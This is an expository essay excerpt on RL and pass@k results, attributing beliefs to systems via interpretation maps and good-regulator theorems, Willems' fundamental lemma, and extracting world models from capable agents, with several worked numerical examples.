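Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail on any single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 821 mathematics problems that were not in its reinforcement training.

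| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Testing the untrained model once per problem would have missed about six in seven of the problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Training nearly tripled its success on one attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On a 30-problem contest, a model trained in this way solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

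A correct answer in 256 attempts might be a lucky guess, which shows ability only in the weak sense that someone who rolls a six was able to roll one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard arithmetic problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives this concern more weight. It proposes a score that counts correct reasoning as well as correct answers, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

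In another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the falling scores but explain them differently. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't add to the set of solvable problems. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, so it loses rare solutions to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, the score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although more stopped being solvable.

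Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves when such losses must occur. Suppose a model uses method A 90% of the time and method B the other 10%. Of four problems, A solves the first three and B solves only the fourth. Training that raises A's share to 99% increases average success on one attempt from 70% to 74.5%, but lowers the chance of solving the fourth problem within 256 attempts from almost 100% to 92%. Liu shows that if every method solves some problems that no other method can, any gain in average success on one attempt makes the model less likely to solve some problem. If the problems that suffer include the hardest ones, the base model must overtake the trained one given enough attempts. Otherwise, it may not. However, Liu's model of training only shifts probability among a fixed set of methods, so the theorem doesn't establish whether real training ever creates a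 new one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning learns little from a problem on which every attempt fails, because no answer does better than the others. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplied solutions from a teacher model to 20 problems near the limit of what each model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Across five models, the average score for 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain may reflect a capability that the teacher helped to create. But 20 worked solutions per round is not much training, so by Harding and Sharadin's reasoning the gain could also reflect a capability that the base models already had.

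The number of attempts isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Some of the problems that seemed to become solvable through training may therefore have been solvable all along.

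## The view that beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation

A model's chance of solving a problem is a fact about its parameters, even if 256 attempts are too few to measure it. It is less clear that a system's beliefs are also facts of this kind. Someone with the full table of the five-state machine can work out its output after any inputs, but the table doesn't show which states, if any, are beliefs, or what those beliefs are about. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and their co-authors therefore treat beliefs as part of an interpretation that an observer chooses. In their work on "as-if" agency, they ask which interpretations a system's workings permit, and leave open whether the system is really an agent.

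### Dennett's stances

The starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "True Believers". *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains that Dennett compared several ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how most people predict a computer. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and that nothing more is needed. Martians who could predict us from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs to us, but they would miss a real pattern in what we do.

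A thermostat passes this test with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Dennett pointed out that little ties such a belief to temperature, since the same mechanism, connected to other devices, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. A robot with cameras and many other sensors is harder to reinterpret, because it would respond if it were moved from a house to a train.

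### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposed a test of consistency, whereas Dennett's test compares predictions. The observer already knows how the machine's physical state changes, and chooses a set of hidden states, a model of them and an interpretation map ψ. The hidden states need not exist outside the interpretation. The model κ(h′, i | h) gives the probability that hidden state h changes to h′ and the machine receives input i. The map assigns each machine state x a belief about the hidden state, in which h has probability ψ(h | x).

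The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule demands. Whenever input i can take the machine from x to x′, every hidden state h′ has to satisfy

Σₕ κ(h′, i | h) ψ(h | x) = W · ψ(h′ | x′),

where W is again the probability that the model gave to i. This is the update of a POMDP filter without the actions. A filter computes the new belief, whereas here the observer checks that the belief already assigned to x′ is the right one.

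Consider a counter that adds 1 for each input "left" and subtracts 1 for each "right". We can interpret it as an agent listening for the tiger with 85% accuracy, so that a count of 2 means a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. If we assume 75% accuracy instead, the same count means 0.9. We could also interpret the counter as working out which of two biased coins someone is flipping. All these interpretations satisfy the condition at every count, so no experiment on the counter could decide between them. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor allow that wider evidence might, such as evidence that a designer had one of them in mind.

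The beliefs can also be false. The condition involves only the machine and the chosen model, so an observer can still interpret the counter as listening for a tiger when a random number generator supplies its inputs.

Even so, some machines have no interesting interpretation. Suppose that every input could take a finite machine from any state to any state. For a state x and an input that the model considers possible there, the belief at x and the input determine the new belief. Since any state could come next, all states must share that belief. This argument, like the general condition for finite machines, depends only on which states can follow which in one step, not on how probable those steps are. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any state would therefore rule out every non-trivial interpretation, which is a severe result for real devices. The result follows from requiring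 exact updating, and Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating.

### Adding actions and goals

A reasoner of this kind has no goals. Biehl and Virgo added them by letting the observer choose a whole POMDP, with rewards. The machine's actions may influence the hidden states in the model. The beliefs must still update correctly, and in every state the output must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state:

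λ(x) = π*(ψ(x)),

where π* is the POMDP's optimal policy. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The rewards belong to the interpretation, and the machine never observes them.

Because this definition concerns internal states, it can distinguish machines that behave alike. The three-state machine for Sondik's problem soon takes the same actions as a machine that stores the exact belief. But it doesn't meet the definition for that problem, because no way of assigning one belief to each state makes the beliefs update exactly.

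But a POMDP that a machine solves is easy to find. For the five-state machine, we can imagine a hidden dial with five positions that moves according to the machine's own table as random letters a and b arrive. The reward is 1 for giving the output that the table lists for the dial's position, and 0 otherwise. If we interpret each machine state as certainty that the dial is in the matching position, every belief updates correctly and every output is optimal. The same construction works for any deterministic Moore machine. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever a person already does.

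McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reached a similar result without looking at internal states. They pair a system with an imagined environment in which a success may occur at each step. They call the system optimal if no other behaviour gives a higher probability of at least one success. Every system is optimal for some environment, such as one where success is certain whatever the system does. A system is the *only* optimal one for some environment exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. A system that randomises between two actions cannot be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, then always taking the better action is optimal too.

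The beliefs in these interpretations update by Bayes' rule, but oddly, the system must also assume it has not yet succeeded, although it can't observe success. This is because its later actions can affect the chance of at least one success only if none has happened so far. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in the companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task.

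McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any inputs, over any number of trials, and so isn't limited to a history. The choice between interpretations therefore remains open even when the observer knows all of the system's behaviour, as it does for Armstrong and Mindermann's observer.

### Inputs the model calls impossible

If the model gives an input probability zero, both sides of the consistency condition are zero, whatever belief the observer has assigned to the next state. A filter cannot update on such an input, whereas an interpretation remains consistent but no longer restricts how the machine responds to it.

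Virgo, Biehl and McGregor illustrate this with a machine that has three states and two inputs. We can think of the inputs as an error-free sensor's readings of a lamp that is always red or always green. One state then means that the two colours are equally likely, one means certainty of red, and one means certainty of green. A red reading moves the machine from the uncertain state to the "red" state, and a green reading moves it to the "green" state. Further readings of the same colour change nothing.

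In the "red" state, the model rules out a green reading. If one came anyway, the machine might switch to "green", go back to being uncertain, stay in "red" or pick a state at random. Machines that differ only in this response share the same consistent interpretation, and they pass through the same states as long as the readings never change colour. So an observer whose interpretation fits ten thousand red readings can't use it to predict the response to a green one.

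Biehl and Virgo consider this reasonable, since an interpretation on which an input can't occur should imply nothing about what happens when it does. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention that the observer could instead leave some states without any belief, add conditions that keep beliefs meaningful after impossible inputs, or use only models in which every input is possible. The last option would rule out some interpretations. If the lamp's sensor had an error rate of 1%, a second red reading would have to make red more probable than the first one did. The machine stays in the same state after the second reading, so the probability it assigns to red can't rise, and the interpretation fails.

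### Every good regulator has a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is narrower than the title. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, it applies to a regulator that observes the system's whole state, makes the outcome as predictable as possible and never randomises needlessly. The theorem shows that the regulator's action must be a function of the system's state, but it does not specify the regulator's internal structure. One reader objected in a comment that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything.

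Under the internal model principle, a related result from control theory, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of their source. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that a controller with such a model also has a consistent interpretation, although a simple one in which its inputs never affect its beliefs. They also criticised the principle's assumptions, including that the controller stops responding to the system it controls once that system is on target. This assumption fails if the controller must keep correcting for noise.

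In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a "good regulator theorem" that needs no such assumptions, because an observer attributes the model to the agent. They replaced probabilities with possibilities, so a belief is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. A set with one member represents certainty, and the set of all states represents having no information. The empty set is an "absurd" belief, which no state of the environment could make true.

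The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning that a pair in R always leads to a pair in R. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, because a run that starts in R never leaves G. Reachable sets are also forward-closed.

The observer can then read beliefs off R and goals off G:

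ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

We update a belief by taking each environment state in ψ(x), working out what the agent's action would turn it into, and keeping the results that fit the new sensor value. The belief assigned to the agent's next state must include all the states we kept. It may also include other states, in which case the observer treats the agent as having forgotten something.

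The theorem is that R is a regulating set exactly when ψ and φ meet three requirements: the beliefs update consistently, every ψ(x) lies within φ(x), and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. The proof translates each requirement into one about R:

- Some ψ(x) is non-empty exactly when R is.
- Every ψ(x) lies within φ(x) exactly when R lies within G.
- Suppose that (x, y) is in R and leads to (x′, y′). Forward closure requires (x′, y′) to be in R, which by the definition of ψ means that y′ is in ψ(x′). Consistent updating requires the same thing, because y is in ψ(x) and leads to y′ with the sensor value that the agent received.

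### A thermostat with three states

The example of a thermostat shows how much depends on R. The thermostat has three states, "heat", "idle" and "broken", and the room is either cold or warm. At each step the heater determines the new temperature, regardless of the old one, and the sensor reports it. A working thermostat switches to "idle" after a warm reading and to "heat" after a cold one, while a broken thermostat stays broken.

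| Thermostat now | Heater | New temperature and reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | On | Warm | Idle |
| Idle | Off | Cold | Heat |
| Broken | Off | Cold | Broken |

Suppose the observer counts every pair as good unless the thermostat is broken. The pair (heat, cold) leads to (idle, warm), which leads back to (heat, cold), so these two pairs form a regulating set. The other two good pairs, (heat, warm) and (idle, cold), lead into this cycle, and the observer may add either or both of them. This gives four regulating sets, each with its own beliefs:

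| Regulating set R | Belief in "heat" | Belief in "idle" | Belief in "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (heat, cold) and (idle, warm) | Cold | Warm | Empty |
| The same, with (heat, warm) | Cold or warm | Warm | Empty |
| The same, with (idle, cold) | Cold | Cold or warm | Empty |
| All four good pairs | Cold or warm | Cold or warm | Empty |

An observer can interpret the same working thermostat, in the same room, as having different beliefs. On the smallest set, the thermostat is always certain of the temperature, and it is always right if it starts in that set. On the largest set, it never has any information. A warm reading as it switches from "heat" to "idle" would justify certainty, but the observer treats the thermostat as forgetting the reading at once.

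The "broken" state has the empty belief throughout because no pair in R contains it. This results from the observer's choice of G, so it isn't evidence that a broken thermostat holds contradictory beliefs. An observer who counted every pair as good could choose R = {(broken, cold)} and credit the broken thermostat with knowing for certain that the room is cold.

The beliefs also don't determine what the thermostat would do outside R. In "heat", it never gets a cold reading, because the heater always warms the room. If it did get one, it would stay in "heat". Suppose a second thermostat is the same except that a cold reading in "heat" would blow a fuse and send it to "broken". In this room, the two have the same regulating sets, the same beliefs and, if they start in the same working state, the same history. But if the heater failed, the first would keep calling for heat and the second would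 break.

### How much the observer chooses

If an observer can call the same thermostat either certain or ignorant, attributing beliefs to it may seem arbitrary. The theorem also seems to apply too widely. Virgo and colleagues raise the case of a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible input. If it keeps the door where people want it, it is a good regulator and therefore has a model, though its belief is always R.

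Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the interpretation trivial and say we needn't take it seriously. They treat simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model the same way. These robots have a model in the theorem's sense, though it may be trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs about a case that change with each clue and guide the next step. They don't offer a measure of where a system lies between these extremes, so good regulation alone is no reason to credit a system with a rich model. On the largest regulating set, the working thermostat is no better than the doorstop, because its belief is the same in both states.

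Proponents of this view respond to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a system's dynamics restrict which interpretations are possible, and that these restrictions are real properties of the system. The thermostat example supports this. If "broken" has the empty belief, there are 16 ways to assign beliefs about the room to "heat" and "idle". Only five update consistently. One of those makes every belief empty, and the other four are in the table. All four include "cold" in the belief for "heat" and "warm" in the belief for "idle". Observers can therefore disagree about whether the thermostat is certain, but none can say that "heat" means certainty that the room is warm.

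This holds only if the observer uses the real room as the model. The beliefs update just as well with a model of Dennett's water tank, in which "low" and "high" replace "cold" and "warm". The dynamics restrict how the beliefs fit together more than what the beliefs are about.

An observer who wants to narrow the choice further needs another standard. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, and suggests that Dennett's idea could become a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on jbkjr's essay that even if the intentional stance has predicted an AI system well in every situation so far, this doesn't explain why it should keep doing so in a very different one. jbkjr replied that we can also require the interpretation to predict behavior in new situations, and agreed that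 this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. An observer would have to know about the fuse to tell the two thermostats apart before the heater fails.

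## The view that enough experience reveals the whole system

The thermostat's fuse stays hidden as long as the heater works. A more optimistic view is that such blind spots come from monotonous experience, and that an observer who sees a system respond to enough different inputs will see everything it can do. Control theorists have proved a version of this for linear systems. More recent theorems show how much an observer can learn by giving an agent many different goals.

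### One record of a linear system

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) showed in *A note on persistency of excitation* when one finite record of a linear system is enough to reconstruct every other record of a given length. Control theorists now call this result the fundamental lemma. It relies on superposition, which means that multiplying a possible record of a linear system by a number, or adding two possible records, gives another possible record.

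Take a system with one hidden variable,

x′ = 0.5x + u, y = x,

where u is the input and y the output. If it starts at x = 0 and receives the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, its outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5. Suppose an observer who has this record but not the equation wants to know what happens when the output is 3 and the next two inputs are 2 and −1. The record contains no negative inputs and no output above 1, but the observer can cut it into overlapping windows of two steps and combine them:

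| Window | Inputs | Outputs | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 2, −1 | 3, 3.5 | |

The multipliers produce the required inputs and first output, and the second output is then 3.5, which matches the equation's result of 0.5 · 3 + 2 = 3.5. This works for every two-step trajectory, because the two inputs and the first output determine the second output, and we can choose the last three multipliers to match any values of those three numbers.

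The lemma requires the system to be controllable, meaning that inputs can bring its hidden variables from any values to any others. It also requires the inputs to vary enough. An input sequence is "persistently exciting" of order k if scaling and adding its k-step windows can produce every possible input sequence of that length. To recover all trajectories of L steps from a system with n hidden variables, the lemma requires order L + n. The example requires order 3, which the inputs meet because their three-step windows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues point out in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) that a single input needs at least 2k − 1 steps to reach order k, so five steps is the minimum here.

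Willems and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that the inputs must vary over more steps than a window contains. For example, suppose the inputs alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, which is persistently exciting of order 2 but not 3. If x starts at 2/3, the outputs alternate between 2/3 and 4/3. Unlike a Moore machine, a linear system may respond to an input at once, so a second system could output 2/3 of its current input plus 4/3 of its previous one. If its last input before the record was 0, it would give the same outputs, however long the record became. Two 1's in a row would distinguish the systems, because on the second 1 the original would output 4/3 and the other would output 2.

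This failure depends on the starting value. From x = 0, the outputs would begin 0, 1, 0.5, 1.25, and the windows would be enough to build every two-step trajectory. Markovsky, Prieto-Araujo and Dörfler proved in *On the persistency of excitation* that, for systems with one input, order L works from almost every start, but order L + n is needed to cover all of them. They simulated a system with four hidden variables (n = 4) and used windows of five steps (L = 5). Inputs of orders 5, 8 and 9 all worked from a random start, but only order 9 worked from a start chosen to be difficult.

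An experimenter who must fix the inputs in advance, without knowing the system, needs an input sequence that is persistently exciting of the required order to guarantee a sufficient record. Shakouri (2025) showed in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that for any other input sequence, some controllable system and initial state produce an insufficient record. An experimenter who chooses each input based on earlier outputs can sometimes use a shorter record for a particular system.

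The experimenter also has to know n, or at least an upper limit on it. Without a limit, Moore's objection applies again. Suppose the real system adds an echo to its output that repeats each input ten steps later. It has eleven hidden variables, ten of them to store past inputs, but from rest it produces exactly the five outputs in the example. To cover this system, the inputs must be persistently exciting of order 13, which takes at least 25 steps, and an echo with a longer delay would take more.

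### Variables that the inputs cannot move

In the example that illustrated Kalman's decomposition, no input can move x₂. If the system starts from rest, x₂ therefore stays at zero however much the inputs vary. It is zero in every window and every combination of windows, so the record can't reproduce the doubling that follows a disturbance.

Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021), in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, worked out exactly which trajectories a record yields when some variables are beyond the inputs' control. With sufficiently varied inputs, it yields a trajectory if and only if we can build the trajectory's starting state by adding together:

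- a state that inputs can reach from rest
- a state that has no effect on the output
- a combination of the record's own starting state and the states it would lead to without input

If x₂ is 0.001 at the start of the record instead of zero, the windows contain a small doubling component, which the observer can scale up or down. The record then yields every trajectory of the system. No choice of inputs could have revealed the doubling component if x₂ had started at zero.

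But the observer can't tell from the record whether such an accident was needed. Markovsky and colleagues note that one can't verify controllability from the data. The system with x₂ and its one-variable model produce the same record when started from rest, but only the model is controllable.

The missing trajectories may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the run in progress. Yu and colleagues proved that if the inputs vary enough in the first part of a run, the windows from that part are enough to build every later window of the same run, whether or not the system is controllable. They tested this on a system with four hidden variables and two outputs, one of which the inputs couldn't influence. After 25 steps of small random inputs, a controller that used only the recorded data steered the other output to its target of −3. Data from a different run might not have been enough,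 because that run could have started with different values of the variables that inputs can't move.

Control theorists have since extended the lemma. An unstable system may become unmanageable during one long run, so van Waarde and colleagues proved that several short runs suffice if their inputs together vary enough. In one example, a twenty-step record has gaps, but its three intact stretches of five, six and six steps are enough to identify a system with two hidden variables. *Data-Driven Analysis and Predictive Control of Descriptor Systems* (2025) covers uncontrollable systems whose variables must also satisfy constraints at every moment, as in power and water networks. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) covers systems with infinitely many hidden variables, such as the temperature at every point of a metal rod.

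Noise is a more practical problem, because the original conditions treat a barely detectable variation the same as a large one. Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022), in *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, replaced the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how strongly the inputs excite the system in each direction. Engineers can now design controllers directly from noisy data and still guarantee stability. However, the bounds on these controllers' prediction errors depend on the size of the noise, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026).

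Superposition is harder to replace. *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization* (2026) explains that nonlinear systems lack it, so an observer can't in general build their trajectories by adding up windows. The five-state machine is an extreme case. An observer can't add a record of ab to a record of ba to get the output after aba, and so has to learn such a machine by trying inputs on it.

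### Questioning an agent about its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can extract an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that is sufficiently capable across many tasks, without looking inside the agent.

The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities are fixed, and it is communicating (every state can be reached from every other). A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or at any later time. For example, a maintenance robot might need either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An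 agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The questioner extracts a probability by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The questioner asks it to push the door ten times and to bet on the result with its first action. Turning left is a bet that the door will open at most k times, turning right is a bet that it will open more than k times, and the robot succeeds only if it wins its bet.

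| k | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

An optimal robot turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. From this switch, the questioner can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, and needs to see only the robot's first action on each goal to do so.

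Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and P̂ the questioner's estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, when P is 0.5. A goal of this depth involves fifty attempts, because the bet counts as one sub-goal and each attempt counts as two.

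Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, the bound is 0.071, even though such an agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. The bound is less informative about rare events. For P = 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that a rare transition exists.

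The formula divides by zero when n = 1, so Richens and colleagues separately studied myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. They constructed a myopic agent that is optimal whatever value a transition probability has. Its choices don't constrain that probability, so optimal behaviour on immediate goals doesn't require a model of the environment.

They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the training ten times with different records. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. Even so, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error shrank roughly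 in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04.

Richens and colleagues see the theorem as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without internal models because the world is its own best model. If they are right, training an agent for long and varied tasks is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. But they add that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

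### What the questioning requires

The proof fails if the environment isn't communicating. Suppose an agent chooses the inputs to the five-state machine and can see its state. From state 0, no input leads to state 4, so every policy has zero chance of achieving a goal that requires state 4, and the questioner learns nothing from the agent's first action. The machine also never returns from state 3, so the agent can try input a in state 2 only once, and a goal that requires fifty attempts is impossible. If we removed state 4 and sent the b-arrow of state 3 back to state 0, the questions would work, and the bound would be zero because every transition would have probability 0 or 1.

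The questioner must also present one goal after another from the same starting point and with the same past, as if they had a fresh copy of the agent each time. This resembles Moore's multiple experiment, with goals in place of input sequences. An observer who merely watched an optimal robot pursue the single goal with k = 2 would see it turn right, and could conclude only that the door opens on at least about 26% of pushes. The agent's ordinary history usually contains few of the necessary goals.

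The questioner recovers a model of the environment, which doesn't describe the agent's hidden states. One robot might calculate its bets from an explicit model of the door, while another might look them up in a table. If they always chose the same actions, the questioner would extract the same probabilities from both. Either robot could also have a state in which it ignores its goal. If none of the questions triggered that state, the estimates would be just as accurate.

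Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know more than its behaviour shows, for instance if it has a good model but plans badly. Researchers who can inspect its internal activations might find such knowledge even when asking it about goals does not reveal it, but asking also works on an agent whose parameters are secret. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, even if that model is wrong, the same procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the environment's. We then learn what the agent expects of the world, but not how it stores those expectations or what else its internal states do.

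### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For an agent that randomises, the questioner records which first action is more likely. The failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin on every question would have a failure rate of at most 1/2 and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, since for P = 0.5, fifty attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.121 instead of 0.075.

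Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that don't randomise. The questioner can ask a robot to bet either that the sticky door will open on the first push or that it will stay shut on each of the first s pushes. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance that it stays shut is 0.343 for three pushes in a row and 0.240 for four. An optimal robot therefore bets on "shut" for s = 3 and on "open" for s = 4. These two answers alone show that the probability of opening lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

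More surprisingly, the result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent, provided that the goals refer to the real states. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can act at random and achieve the goal without noticing, because there is no deadline and random actions will eventually produce the required number of attempts. But it still has to know the transition probability to choose the better bet, and the questioner can infer the probability from that choice.

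This result depends on how the questioner phrases the goals. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations and all states look alike, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions between them. Its choices then provide no information about those transitions. A penalty for delay might also invalidate the theorem, since acting at random would no longer be as good as any other strategy.

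Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that an agent do reasonably well on every goal in the set with the weaker requirement of a good average. His proofs rest on a fact about bets. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8, an agent that chooses the wrong side with probability w falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction 0.75w. An agent that falls short by only 5% must therefore choose the right side at least 93% of the time. In the same way, an agent with a good average must choose correctly on most bets that aren't close to even.

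When the state is hidden, Nayebi lets the agent bet on future observations. He proved that an agent can't do well on such bets unless its memory distinguishes histories that call for different bets. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, and another has heard it on the right three times and then on the left once. Both last heard it on the left, but the probability of hearing it on the left next is 0.829 for the first and 0.171 for the second. An agent that remembers only the last sound must bet the same way in both cases, so its average success rate is 0.5, about 40% below the best possible rate. An observer who sees an agent do much better than this can conclude that it remembers more than the last sound.

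However, even perfect betting doesn't reveal the exact probabilities. An agent should bet on "left" whether its probability is 0.745 or 0.829, and Nayebi constructed two POMDPs in which the best bets after a certain history are always the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the questioner can let the agent choose between a bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the bet to eight of them if the probability is 0.829 and to seven if it is 0.745. Dividing these counts by ten gives estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, each within 0.05 of the true probability.

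Some facts remain out of reach even if the questioner recovers every transition probability exactly. Nayebi illustrates this with two models in which a hidden coin toss helps to determine the next state, which is 0 or 1:

| Hidden coin | Model A, action 0 | Model A, action 1 | Model B, action 0 | Model B, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each action leads to each state half the time. Suppose the agent chose action 0 and the next state was 1, so the coin must have shown 1. If the agent had chosen action 1 instead, the next state would still have been 1 in model A, but 0 in model B. No experiment can distinguish the models, because the agent can take only one action per toss. This problem does not arise in a deterministic system such as the five-state machine, where the table determines what any other input would have done.

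### Hidden states in one long record

An observer without a capable agent to question can still act at random and study the results. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, developed a method for learning a POMDP from one long record of random actions and the resulting observations. The learner knows the possible actions and observations, but must infer the number of hidden states, the transitions between them and the observations they produce.

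Their method starts with a table of how often each sequence of future observations follows each past sequence. Given unlimited data and certain conditions on the transitions and observations, the number of independent rows in the table equals the number of hidden states. The method then looks for states that produce different observations under actions that don't erase information about the previous state. If all states differ in this way, as in the tiger problem, it recovers the whole POMDP. Otherwise it groups states that produce the same observations, and recovers only the probabilities of being in each group and of moving between groups.

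Random exploration also has to keep returning to every state. If the learner gets trapped in one part of the system, as it would in state 3 of the five-state machine, it learns only that part.

Shaw and colleagues proved that, with a single record, no method can always do better than groups. Their example has three hidden states in a row, left, middle and right, and three actions. "Sense" outputs 1 in the left state and 0 otherwise. "Reset" gives the same output and moves the system to the left state. "Float" always outputs 0 and moves the system at random. An alternative system with different float probabilities matches their example on every possible experiment after a reset. The float probabilities for both are below.

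| State before float | Original: left, middle, right | Alternative: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| Middle | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Right | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

After a reset and two floats, for instance, the chance of being in the left state is 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.41 in the original and 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.526 · 0.475 ≈ 0.41 in the alternative.

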